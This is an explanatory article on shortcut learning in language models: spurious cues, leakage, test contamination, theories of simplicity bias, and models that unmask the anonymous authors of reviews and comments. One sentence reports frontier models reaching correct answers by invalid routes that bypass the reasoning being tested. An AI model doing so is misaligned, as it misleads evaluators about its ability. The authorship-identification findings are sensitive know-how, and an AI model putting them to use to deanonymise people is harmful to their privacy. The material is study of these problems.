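# Shortcut learning in language models: incidental cues in text and the checks that expose them

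## What a shortcut in text is

Shortcut learning happens when a trained system gets the right answers by using a rule its makers did not intend. The rule works on the data used to build and test the system but fails on other data. Researchers have found shortcut learning in image classifiers, medical diagnosis and language models, and many call it the Clever Hans effect.

Hans was a horse whose owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him around Germany in the early 1900s as able to add, read, keep track of the calendar and recognise musical notes. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager and a zoo director, correctly concluded that no tricks were involved, but did not explain how Hans did it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found out through tests he describes in *Clever Hans* (1907). He showed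 Hans cards with numerals on them. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 when nobody present did. For sums, two men each whispered a number into Hans's ear, so that only he could know the total. He got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men repeated the tests knowing the answer.

So Hans was getting the answers from the questioner, apparently by sight. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could still see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Watching von Osten closely, Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. After asking a question, people bent forward a little to watch the hoof, and when the count reached the right number they unknowingly gave a tiny upward jerk of the head. Pfungst then gave the cue on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the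 fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. About two dozen more tests of this kind had the same result. Hans was responding to the jerk, which he could detect reliably from three and a half metres away, rather than doing arithmetic.

### The terms, with an example from clinical interviews

Interview transcripts can contain a similar shortcut. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell depressed people from controls using either the participant's words alone or the interviewer's words alone. On ANDROIDS, a set of interviews with 116 Italian speakers, one model reached an F1 of 0.79 from the participants' words and 0.98 from the interviewers'. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases that are flagged.) In two English-language collections, a second type of model concentrated on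 a few questions, such as whether the person still goes to therapy and finds it useful. Interviewers adapt their questions to probe for symptoms, so the questions contain clues to the diagnosis. Burdisso and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out this adaptation for one of those collections in *DAIC-WOZ*.

The 0.98 probably overstates the effect, since it comes from the same data that Watawana and colleagues used to choose the best configuration. On held-out interviews, the same type of model did worse with the interviewer's words than with the participant's in one English collection (0.53 against 0.68) but better in the other (0.56 against 0.40).

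Here the diagnosis is the *target*, which is what the model has to predict. The way participants talk is the *intended signal*, the information the model is meant to use. The interviewer's questions are an *incidental cue*, another property of the text that may happen to correlate with the target. Topic, length, style and traces of the author's background can also be incidental cues. A *shortcut* is a rule that predicts the target from such a cue, such as "predict depression if the interviewer asks whether therapy is useful". It fails when the cue no longer correlates with the target, for instance when an interviewer asks everyone that question.

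A *spurious correlation* is the link that a shortcut exploits, one that holds in the data at hand but not in the situations the model is meant for. The correlation is a property of the data, and the shortcut is the model's reliance on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey, makes the same distinction. It divides the features of an input into those relevant to solving the task as intended and all the others. Any correlation between the others and the target counts as spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on one. Some of these correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, which is a problem if a classifier is supposed to look at the bird. Others come from how someone collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry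 a photographer's signature. With student essays, a correlation that exists in the world might be that longer essays tend to be better, and one that comes from data collection might be that all the good essays in the file came from one school.

Machine-learning papers often use *confounder* loosely to mean the cue itself. Steinmann and colleagues recommend reserving the word for its causal meaning: a common cause that makes two things correlate. Suppose one clinic had supplied most of the depressed participants and another most of the controls, each with its own interviewer. The clinic would then be a confounder, because it would affect both the wording of the transcript and the odds that the speaker is depressed. The text would seem to predict the diagnosis, but only because both depended on the clinic.

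### Why an ordinary test misses it

A language model assigns probabilities to words, and researchers commonly turn one into a predictor in three ways. In fine-tuning, they add a small output layer and train it on labelled texts, usually along with the rest of the model. One of the two model types in the depression study was built this way. In prompting, they give the model an instruction and a text, and use its written answer as the prediction. In probing, they record the model's internal activations while it processes each text and train a small classifier, called a probe, on those activations.

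Fine-tuned models and probes learn from labelled examples, so they can pick up any cue those examples contain. A model prompted without examples can't learn a dataset's quirks from the prompt, but it may already have learned associations that match them in its original training. Models that reason at length before answering can also take shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) documents frontier models reaching correct answers by invalid routes that bypass the reasoning being tested. Blocking those routes lowered the models' accuracy by varying amounts.

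The usual safeguard is to split the labelled data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split puts the same cues in both parts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes change places, because it has learned to use location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separate the two classes in the original data, so a test drawn from that data cannot show which one a network uses.

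Many rules fit the training data, fewer also fit a test set from the same source, and fewer still keep working when the data changes. In the general definition, a shortcut is a rule that works on that test set but fails on the changed data, while the intended solution works on both.

Suppose we have 1,000 texts, half of them positive for some target and half negative. 80% of the positive texts and 20% of the negative texts are about topic A, and the rest are about topic B.

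| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 400 | 100 |
| Negative | 100 | 400 |

A model given only the topic can answer "positive" for A and "negative" for B. It gets 400 positives and 400 negatives right, for an accuracy of 80%. A random split keeps roughly the same proportions in the training and test sets, so held-out accuracy is also about 80%. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive scores above a randomly drawn negative with ties counted as half, is 0.80. The positive is about A and the negative about B in 64% of pairs, and the two tie in another 32% because they share a topic.

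If we rebalance the test set so that each topic is half positive and half negative, the same rule gets 250 right and 250 wrong in each topic. Accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, which is chance, even though the model hasn't changed. A paper that presented the original 80% as evidence that writing style predicts the outcome would have had no support for that claim.

### Leakage and memorisation

Leakage can inflate scores in much the same way as a shortcut. It occurs when the answer, or a near restatement of it, gets into the input. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. A text example would be a product review that still contains its star rating. When the model goes into use, a leaked answer is normally missing because nobody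 has it yet, whereas an incidental cue is usually still present but its link to the target changes.

The boundary between leakage and shortcuts depends on how leakage is defined. Kapoor and Narayanan, who found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields, define it broadly enough to include unrepresentative test sets, so some of their cases would count as shortcuts under the definitions above. The interviewer's questions are also a borderline case, because some of them respond to what the participant has just said.

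The other fault is memorisation, which can occur when the test items appear in the model's training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition maths problems. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to the ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the scores fell to those of models trained without the test, which were close to zero. These models had at most 344 million parameters and no mathematical ability. A stronger model would presumably keep part of its score, which would make the memorised part harder to detect. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of benchmarks, warns that memorised partial answers or closely related material can also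 undermine a result.

Memorisation is tied to particular items, whereas a shortcut carries over to any new item with the same cue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) used this difference in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* to investigate why models still do fairly well on a familiar test of natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) after every noun is deleted. The models might have memorised the items, or they might be relying on giveaway words, such as negations, that survive the deletion. The researchers assembled 368 new items from material too recent to be in any of the models' training data, including 168 in the familiar test's style and 148 that avoided its best-known giveaways. Without nouns, all eight large language models kept more of their performance on the familiar-style items than on those that avoided the giveaways. When the researchers instead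 deleted the small function words that carry the giveaways, this advantage reversed. Memorisation can't explain a pattern in unpublished items, so a shortcut is much the better explanation here.

### Availability, reliance and surviving ability

"Is there a shortcut?" combines three questions that need different evidence. *Availability* is whether the data contains a cue that could be used to predict the target. *Reliance* is whether this particular model uses the cue. *Surviving ability* is how much accuracy remains without it. Pfungst had evidence on each. He established availability by watching questioners and finding the jerk, and reliance by delaying the jerk and getting 14 for 3 plus 4. He measured surviving ability with the tests in which nobody knew the answer, and he attributed even the few correct taps there to chance.

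A model may ignore a cue that is available in its training data, so the 80% in the topic example is a warning about the dataset and does not show that any particular model uses topic. A model may also rely completely on a cue even when the intended signal is available. Suppose the same 1,000 texts have a feature of style that points to the correct label 65% of the time, equally often in both topics and for both labels. The most accurate rule on the original data still follows the topic whenever topic and style disagree, because topic is right more often. A model that learns this rule gives the same answers as the topic-only model, so it scores 80% on the original set and 50% on the rebalanced one. A new model trained on rebalanced texts could reach 65% by using style. The first model's drop to 50% therefore shows that it did not use style, but leaves open whether style predicts the label.

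Talman and Chatzikyriakidis express what remains as a share of the score above chance:

R = 100 × (score after the change − chance) / (original score − chance)

R is 100 if the model loses none of its score and 0 if the score falls to chance. In the example, the model that follows the topic has an R of 0 on the rebalanced set. Comparing the retrained model's 65% with the original 80% would give an R of 50.

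Any such figure assumes that the cue has been removed. Before Pfungst got his large blinders, von Osten had agreed only to small ones that stuck out from the horse's head. In 25 tests with these, Hans certainly could not see the questioner, and he got 24% right. In another 39, nobody could be sure whether he could see the questioner, and he got 72% right. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as blind ones, so Hans seemed able to calculate because he was right more than half the time, supposedly without seeing the questioner.

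### When a cue is fair evidence

Topic is fair evidence if the aim is only to forecast which texts will turn out positive, and future texts will show the same link. Topic becomes a shortcut when the claim is that style predicts the outcome. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point with their bird example. If the task were to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one.

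Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious when it isn't causal, but such a correlation can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since both follow the phase of the moon, yet someone could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed, only 12 took the causal view. The others mostly judged a correlation by what it was used for, with criteria such as whether it was relevant to the task or would hold on new data. A forecaster who uses a text's topic has to consider whether its link to the outcome will hold on new data, while someone making a claim about style has to account for topic even if that link always holds.

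## Theory: when a cue is spurious and why training picks it up

Calling a correlation spurious requires a view of which features should matter. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strict view that no single word should matter by itself in tasks that require real understanding of language. They call a task a competency problem if knowing that a text contains a particular word never changes the probability of any label. With two labels, the texts containing any given word would split evenly between them.

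Real film reviews are not like this, since most of those containing "amazing" are positive. But a fluent reader doesn't judge a review by that one word, because it could follow "far from" or be sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues accept the word as fair evidence when the aim is only to sort reviews, but not when it is to test understanding.

### A test for single words

The definition leads to a simple statistical test of whether a word leans towards a label:

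z = (observed share − expected share) / √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of items containing the word, and p is the share that would have the label if the word carried no information. Suppose a word occurs in 100 items of a three-label task and 60 of them have the same label. Then p is 1/3, the denominator is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 100), or about 0.047, and z is (0.600 − 0.333) / 0.047, or about 5.7. If we had picked this word in advance, any z above 2.3 would be significant at the 1% level. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset with three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), so they divided the 1% by 28,000. That raises the threshold to about 5, which this word still exceeds.

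Because z grows with the square root of n, a word in 10,000 items reaches the same 5.7 when 36% of them share a label. A high z is therefore strong evidence that a word is correlated with a label, even if the correlation is weak. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to", which a ranking by strength of correlation would miss. Models seem to learn the correlations that the test detects. Given single words as input, a model fine-tuned on SNLI assigned each label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher, on average, for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. Single words are unusual inputs, though, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

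Many of these words get into a dataset through the habits of the people who write it. A writer who needs a sentence contradicting "a man is playing a guitar" may well use "nobody". Gardner and colleagues model such a habit as selective rejection. The writer thinks of an item and, if it pairs the word with the label that feels wrong, discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Without the habit, items containing the word would be split evenly between two labels. With it, the writer keeps all the items with the favoured label but only a fraction 1 − r of the others, so the favoured label's share is 1/(2 − r). If the writer discards half of the items that feel wrong, the share rises from 50% to 67%.

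Collecting more items from the same writers does not change that share and only makes the bias easier to detect. Recruiting more writers helps if their habits differ, but not with habits they have in common, such as those that come from the instructions everyone received.

### Informative words and harmful words

The z test flags every word that carries information about the label, and Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that this treats very different cases alike. He uses a toy set of restaurant reviews in which each sentence has a food, a verb such as "is" or "isn't", and a description, in that order. The sentiment depends only on the verb and the description. Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of the pizza sentences and 20% of the sushi sentences are positive. "Pizza" now predicts sentiment as well as topic did in the earlier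 example with 1,000 texts. "Delicious" also predicts sentiment, so the test would flag both words.

Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the sentiment of a sentence unchanged, whereas replacing "delicious" with "greasy" usually reverses it. A rule based on "pizza" will fail in a town that prefers sushi, but one based on "delicious" should generalize better, because the meanings of words are more stable than how often people use them together. Relying on an informative word is therefore not always harmful.

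A word can also look uninformative when the label depends on it. In the toy reviews, a positive sentence contains either "is delicious" or "isn't disappointing", and a negative one contains "is disappointing" or "isn't delicious". If all four are equally common, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment on its own, yet changing either one reverses it. Every word is uninformative only in this mix, where half of all sentences contain a negation. If only 10% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones contain a negation, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive.

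Eisenstein concludes that real text will almost never meet the competency condition, and that deciding which correlations are harmful takes knowledge of the task. For example, we know that actors' names shouldn't affect how positive a film review is. A high z is therefore a reason to suspect a word, but someone still has to argue that the label doesn't depend on it.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates cues that are irrelevant to the label from those that the label partly depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Negation is an example of the second kind. A model that detects contradictions should take "not" into account, since removing it can change the answer, but shouldn't conclude from "not" alone that two sentences contradict each other. It is therefore wrong to require either that the word be uninformative or that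 it make no difference to the answer.

### The limits of balancing

Dataset builders often try to remove correlations by balancing, which means adding or deleting items until a cue no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show how this can fail with a training set of just four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
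| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set passes any test on single words. A model could still memorise the word pairs without learning what "not" does. It would then label "not very good" as positive, because that contains "very good", and would have to guess the label for "good" on its own. A dataset can therefore contain a harmful shortcut even when no single word in it appears to predict the label.

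Balancing word pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from this set, because each pair is a whole phrase. "Very good" and every other phrase would be positive half the time and negative half the time. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would have the same effect on any dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps the signal.

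Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that we should want such a level. People fill in what a text leaves out with assumptions that are usually right, such as that someone who receives a gift is pleased. A model trained on data in which recipients are pleased exactly half the time would lose that assumption, and would do worse whenever the text didn't say how the recipient felt. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they would rather models didn't rely on. This argument applies mainly to training data, since balancing a test set doesn't remove knowledge from a model.

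Editing existing items to balance a dataset does not always remove single-word correlations. Gardner and colleagues show, under strong assumptions, that the edited items will be free of them if the edits reverse the label about half the time, whichever words they change. The correlations mostly disappeared in a set of yes/no questions, where the edits came close to that rate, but not in a set of film reviews, where every edit reversed the label.

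Schwartz and Stanovsky propose adding more negation, sarcasm and metaphor to training data instead of balancing it, and letting models decline to answer. They gave a sentiment classifier a sentence whose writer was greatly surprised that a film had turned out differently than expected. A reader can't tell whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier had to choose between positive and negative, and it labeled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Each of three methods for measuring a word's influence ranked "great" or "surprise" among the top three words.

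### What changing the cue should do

Eisenstein's swap of sushi for pizza can also serve as a standard for models. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a cue if changing only the cue leaves its output unchanged. In symbols, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the cue, where X(z) is the text as it would have been with the cue set to z and everything else unchanged.

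We can swap a food or a name by hand, but we can't do the same for many other cues, because nobody knows how an essay would read if its author had grown up somewhere else. So Veitch and colleagues worked out what pattern an invariant predictor must produce in ordinary data, where each text exists in only one version. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. The label causes the text when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the review, or when depression affects how a person talks in an interview. The text causes the label when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, or when someone grades an essay.

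In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, 400 of the 500 on topic A were positive, as were 100 of the 500 on topic B. Suppose first that the label causes the text, and that the writer's style points to the correct label 65% of the time in both topics. A model that uses only style labels 59% of the topic A texts positive and 41% of the topic B texts. This gap arises only because topic A has more positive texts, though it looks like reliance on topic. Among texts that are actually positive, the model labels 65% correctly in each topic.

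Now suppose that the text causes the label. Half of the texts on each topic are clearly written, and readers decide which ones to approve. Texts on topic A mostly appear on a site with generous readers, so readers approve 90% of the clear ones and 70% of the unclear ones. On topic B, they approve only 30% and 10%. The totals are still 400 for topic A and 100 for topic B. A model that approves exactly the clear texts, whatever their topic, approves half of the texts on each topic. But it approves only 56% of the texts that readers approved on topic A, compared with 75% on topic B, where readers rarely approved unclear texts.

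| Share that a model ignoring topic calls positive | All texts, A | All texts, B | Positive texts, A | Positive texts, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | 59% | 41% | 65% | 65% |
| Text causes label | 50% | 50% | 56% | 75% |

If the label causes the text, we should therefore compare the model's outputs across topics among texts with the same label. If the text causes the label and a common cause links topic and label, we should compare them across all texts. The wrong comparison makes a model that ignores the topic appear to depend on it. Training a model to pass the wrong comparison can make it more sensitive to the cue, as happened with a review classifier in one of the experiments by Veitch and colleagues. If the link instead comes from how someone selected the texts, for instance by including only films with at least 100 reviews, the comparison among texts with the same label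 can be the right one even if the text causes the label.

Passing the right comparison doesn't prove invariance, because the comparison covers whole groups of texts and a model's reactions to the cue in individual texts could cancel out. Invariance also isn't always desirable. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore that extra detail, even if using it would improve predictions everywhere. A model can also be invariant to a cue by ignoring the text altogether, so *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, pairs invariance tests with sensitivity tests, where a minimal edit to the text should change the prediction.

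### Why training picks up a cue

None of this explains why a model would use an unreliable cue when it could learn a reliable one. BERT, an early pretrained language model, did so after fine-tuning on natural language inference. It classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet 10% of the training pairs with this kind of overlap had a different label, and probes could read who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

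Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities determine whether a model relies on a cue or on the intended signal. The first is the extractability of the signal relative to that of the cue. Extractability is how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature from the model's representations. They measure it in bits, roughly by adding up the errors the classifier makes while it learns, so an easy feature has a low number. The second quantity is the evidence against the cue, which is the share of training examples that contain the cue but not the signal, so that following the cue gives the wrong answer.

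The first experiment used a small network and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of a 2. When the signal was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned to ignore the cue even though only 0.1% of the examples contradicted it. When the signal was that the first number equalled the last, which took about a thousand times as many bits as the cue, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the cue.

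The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences. In one of the 20 datasets, the signal was whether the verb agreed with its subject, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", and the cue was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. Across the datasets, the easier the signal was to extract relative to the cue, the less evidence a model needed before it used the signal almost perfectly. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. When the signal was easier to extract than the cue, models tended to use it even if the training data did not favour it over the cue. Lovering and colleagues found correlations but did not show that making a signal easier to extract would cause a model to use it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*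 (2023) extended the account to models that learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

An easily extracted cue has an advantage because gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the network's weights in whatever direction most reduces the current error. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this advantage in a simple case. The label depends on whether two bits of the input differ, a rule known as XOR. Neither bit is informative alone, so this is a small example of a competency problem. A third bit, the cue, matches the label in most examples.

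At first the network's response to both the cue and the signal grows exponentially, but the response to the cue has a large head start because the cue reduces the error on its own. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin using the cue alone. Those examples then contribute little error, so training pushes the network only weakly towards XOR. As the number of input bits grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue matches the label and 0% on those where it doesn't, even with enough training for the network to have learned XOR if the cue had been absent.

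The proof covers a two-layer network, which is much simpler than a language model, and assumes that examples contradicting the cue become very rare as the input grows. In simulations where such examples were common enough, the network eventually learned XOR but also kept the cue in a separate group of neurons. A model can therefore learn the intended signal without unlearning the shortcut.

### How the amount of data matters

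Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate when a network will switch from a simple cue to a more complex signal. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, and give each rule a total cost:

total cost = cost of describing the rule + number of examples × extra cost per example from its errors

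Suppose a rule that grades essays by length takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits per essay to correct its errors, while a rule based on the quality of the argument takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 bits per essay. The length rule needs fewer bits in total up to 2,250 essays, and the quality rule needs fewer beyond that. If the length rule made no errors on the training data, it would always need fewer bits, however many essays of the same kind we added.

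More data can also lead a model to rely on spurious cues. With enough examples, the model benefits from learning complicated cues that improve predictions on the training data but don't hold elsewhere. In essays, these might be small habits of style that reveal which school the writer attended. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images of handwritten digits, with colour as the simple cue and a set of watermarks as the complicated one. The amounts of data at which networks switched correlated at 0.976 with the predicted amounts, but the networks shifted gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sharp jump. The theory also doesn't yet cover many overlapping cues that each predict the label a little, which text usually contains.

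Pretraining should help on this account, because a model that has already learned a lot about arguments needs fewer additional bits to describe the quality rule. Pretraining also provides another possible definition of a spurious cue. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes that a correlation in the fine-tuning data is spurious if it is unexpected given what the model learned in pretraining. An unexpected correlation produces a larger gradient, so fine-tuning picks it up readily. This definition doesn't classify as spurious the useful assumptions that Schwartz and Stanovsky want to keep, such as that people like gifts. For the same reason, it would miss any stereotype the model had already learned in pretraining.

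### Simplicity bias in transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and theorists usually describe their preference for simple rules in terms of sensitivity. A rule is sensitive if changing a single symbol of the input often changes the answer. A rule based on the topic of a long text is insensitive, because replacing one word rarely changes the topic. Handling negation correctly requires a more sensitive rule. Gardner and colleagues point out that ordinary datasets do little to rule out insensitive rules, because they rarely contain two texts that differ in just one feature.

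*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers learn more sensitive rules as training goes on, but end up with less sensitive ones than LSTMs, an older type of network. Both types also learned increasingly sensitive rules on two sets of texts labelled for sentiment. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) gave a theoretical reason. On long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive rule only with weights for which a small change ruins the fit. According to the paper, this doesn't settle how well transformers generalise in practice, since an insensitive rule is sometimes the right one.

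A preference for insensitive rules can do harm even without a planted shortcut. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers on bit strings with random errors and tested whether the models had learned the rule for error-free strings. The transformers succeeded on some regular rules but typically failed on randomly chosen ones. The rule that best predicts labels from corrupted inputs is usually less sensitive than the true rule, and the transformers tended to learn the less sensitive one.

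Theory has been less successful at predicting which rules a transformer can't learn. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random initial weights favour insensitive rules, and finds that the bias persists after training. The same theory implies that a rule depending only on the first symbol is effectively unlearnable, yet transformers learned it on inputs of practical length. The strength of the bias also depends on the training method. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) shows in theory that training a transformer with SAM, a variant of gradient descent, reduces the bias towards simple features. Two models trained on the same texts could therefore rely on a cue to different degrees.

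## What a text reveals about its author and origin

A cue can become a shortcut only if the text contains it and the model can extract it. Traces of the author often meet both conditions, even when a human reader would not notice them. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether human researchers and language models could identify which of a group of closely related experts had written a short scientific text. The researchers were right 11% of the time and the models 42%. Someone who checks a dataset by reading it could therefore miss many cues that a model can use.

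### Naming the author of a single text

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave a model a single text and asked who wrote it. The model had no list of candidates, which made the task harder, and no web access or samples of anyone's writing. The researchers had deleted bylines and other direct identifiers from the text but kept indirect clues, such as citations of the author's own work.

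A model might recognise a text it saw in training, so the researchers chose texts for which this was impossible or very unlikely. The largest group is 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published the reviews or who wrote them, and its programme co-chair, who co-wrote the study, ran the tests on them himself. Six researchers also contributed 398 of their own reviews. The other texts all appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The strongest model in the study, Claude Fable 5.2, came out later, in November, but its knowledge cutoff is in June.

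| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% |
| Private reviews from six people | 398 | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Language-technology papers (any co-author) | 120 | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
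| Reddit comments (exact username) | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| Signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% |

Accuracy on the journal reviews is low partly because AI seems to have written many of them. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated, and Fable 5.2's accuracy on the rest is 39%. Accuracy also varies widely between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the comparison with downloadable weights, named the right person for 5% of the ICML reviews.

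A list of possible authors makes identification much more accurate. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on ICML's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The maximum possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. Many labelled datasets have far fewer than 3,672 authors, which should make the authors easier to tell apart.

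### Familiarity with the author

The models had not seen these texts, but they had presumably seen other writing by the same people. To measure this exposure, Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate how well it knew the person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Identification also rose with outside measures of exposure. Fable 5.2 named 2% of Reddit commenters who had not posted in that forum over the previous year and 69% of those with more than 500 posts. It named every story author with over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads and 4% of those without a profile there.

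Guesswork could explain part of the Reddit result, but not all of it. Naming a small forum's most active member would often be right, but that would identify only one user per forum. The comments came from 32 forums, and Fable 5.2 identified about 225 of the 860 users at least once.

The amount of reasoning matters most when an author is barely familiar to the model. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy at identifying the author was 8% at the lowest reasoning setting and 38% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, it was about 90% at every setting. A model can therefore fail to identify the author of a text at one reasoning setting and succeed at another.

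A model that works from a prompt alone, then, can mostly identify only authors who have published a lot. Fine-tuning could make obscure authors identifiable too. If the same person wrote texts in both the training set and the test set, a model can learn that person's habits from the labelled examples.

### Which cues give the author away

Self-citations are the most obvious clue. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 journal reviews that cite the reviewer's own work, but for 17% of the rest. About a quarter of its correct answers therefore came from 7% of the reviews. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the citation, because the 17% includes reviews that Pangram labels as AI-generated, for which models rarely name the right person. Excluding those raises Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy on reviews without a self-citation from 12.5% to 24.6%. Reviewers who cite themselves may also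 be better known in their field, and so easier to identify. Deleting the citations and asking again about the same reviews would show how much the citations themselves help.

A text's topic may also help identify its author, since few people work on some problems. The researchers took 34 recent papers that Pangram labels human-written and gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of each. The model named at least one co-author for 12% of the papers from five topic keywords, for 53% from the title and abstract, and for 76% from the full text.

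The last gap, of 23 percentage points, is an unreliable measure of how much writing style contributes. A title and abstract already contain some of the authors' wording, which would make the gap too small. The full text also adds content, including methods and citations, which would make it too large. The prompts differed too. With the shorter inputs, Opus 5.5 had to name an early-career and a senior researcher who work on the problem, and the prompt included an explicit statement that this was not a question about who wrote the paper. With the full text, it had to name the most likely junior and senior authors. The sample was also small, and the gap amounts to eight papers.

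A larger check used the 789 journal reviews that Pangram does not label as AI-generated. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 28% of the time when given the review, but 2% of the time when given just the title and abstract of the paper under review, so the subject alone seems to reveal very little here. Reviews contain clues other than style, though. For example, Fable 5.2 identified one reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* from a combination of British spelling, a specialist view on economic growth and happiness, and the reviewer's description of themselves as a wellbeing researcher.

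Desai and colleagues also had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text to disguise its author's style while keeping the meaning, then asked Opus 5.5 who wrote it. Random guessing would almost never name the right author, so the share of the original accuracy that remains after rewriting needs almost no correction for chance.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 38% |
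| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 81% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |

Content seems to be the main clue to who wrote the papers and stories, while wording matters more in the private reviews. These shares don't measure the role of content exactly, because an AI paraphrase can remove identifying details or preserve habits of style. It also adds features of AI prose, which may make a model less likely to name a human author. Still, paraphrasing a dataset with AI clearly doesn't make it anonymous.

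### Age, income and social background

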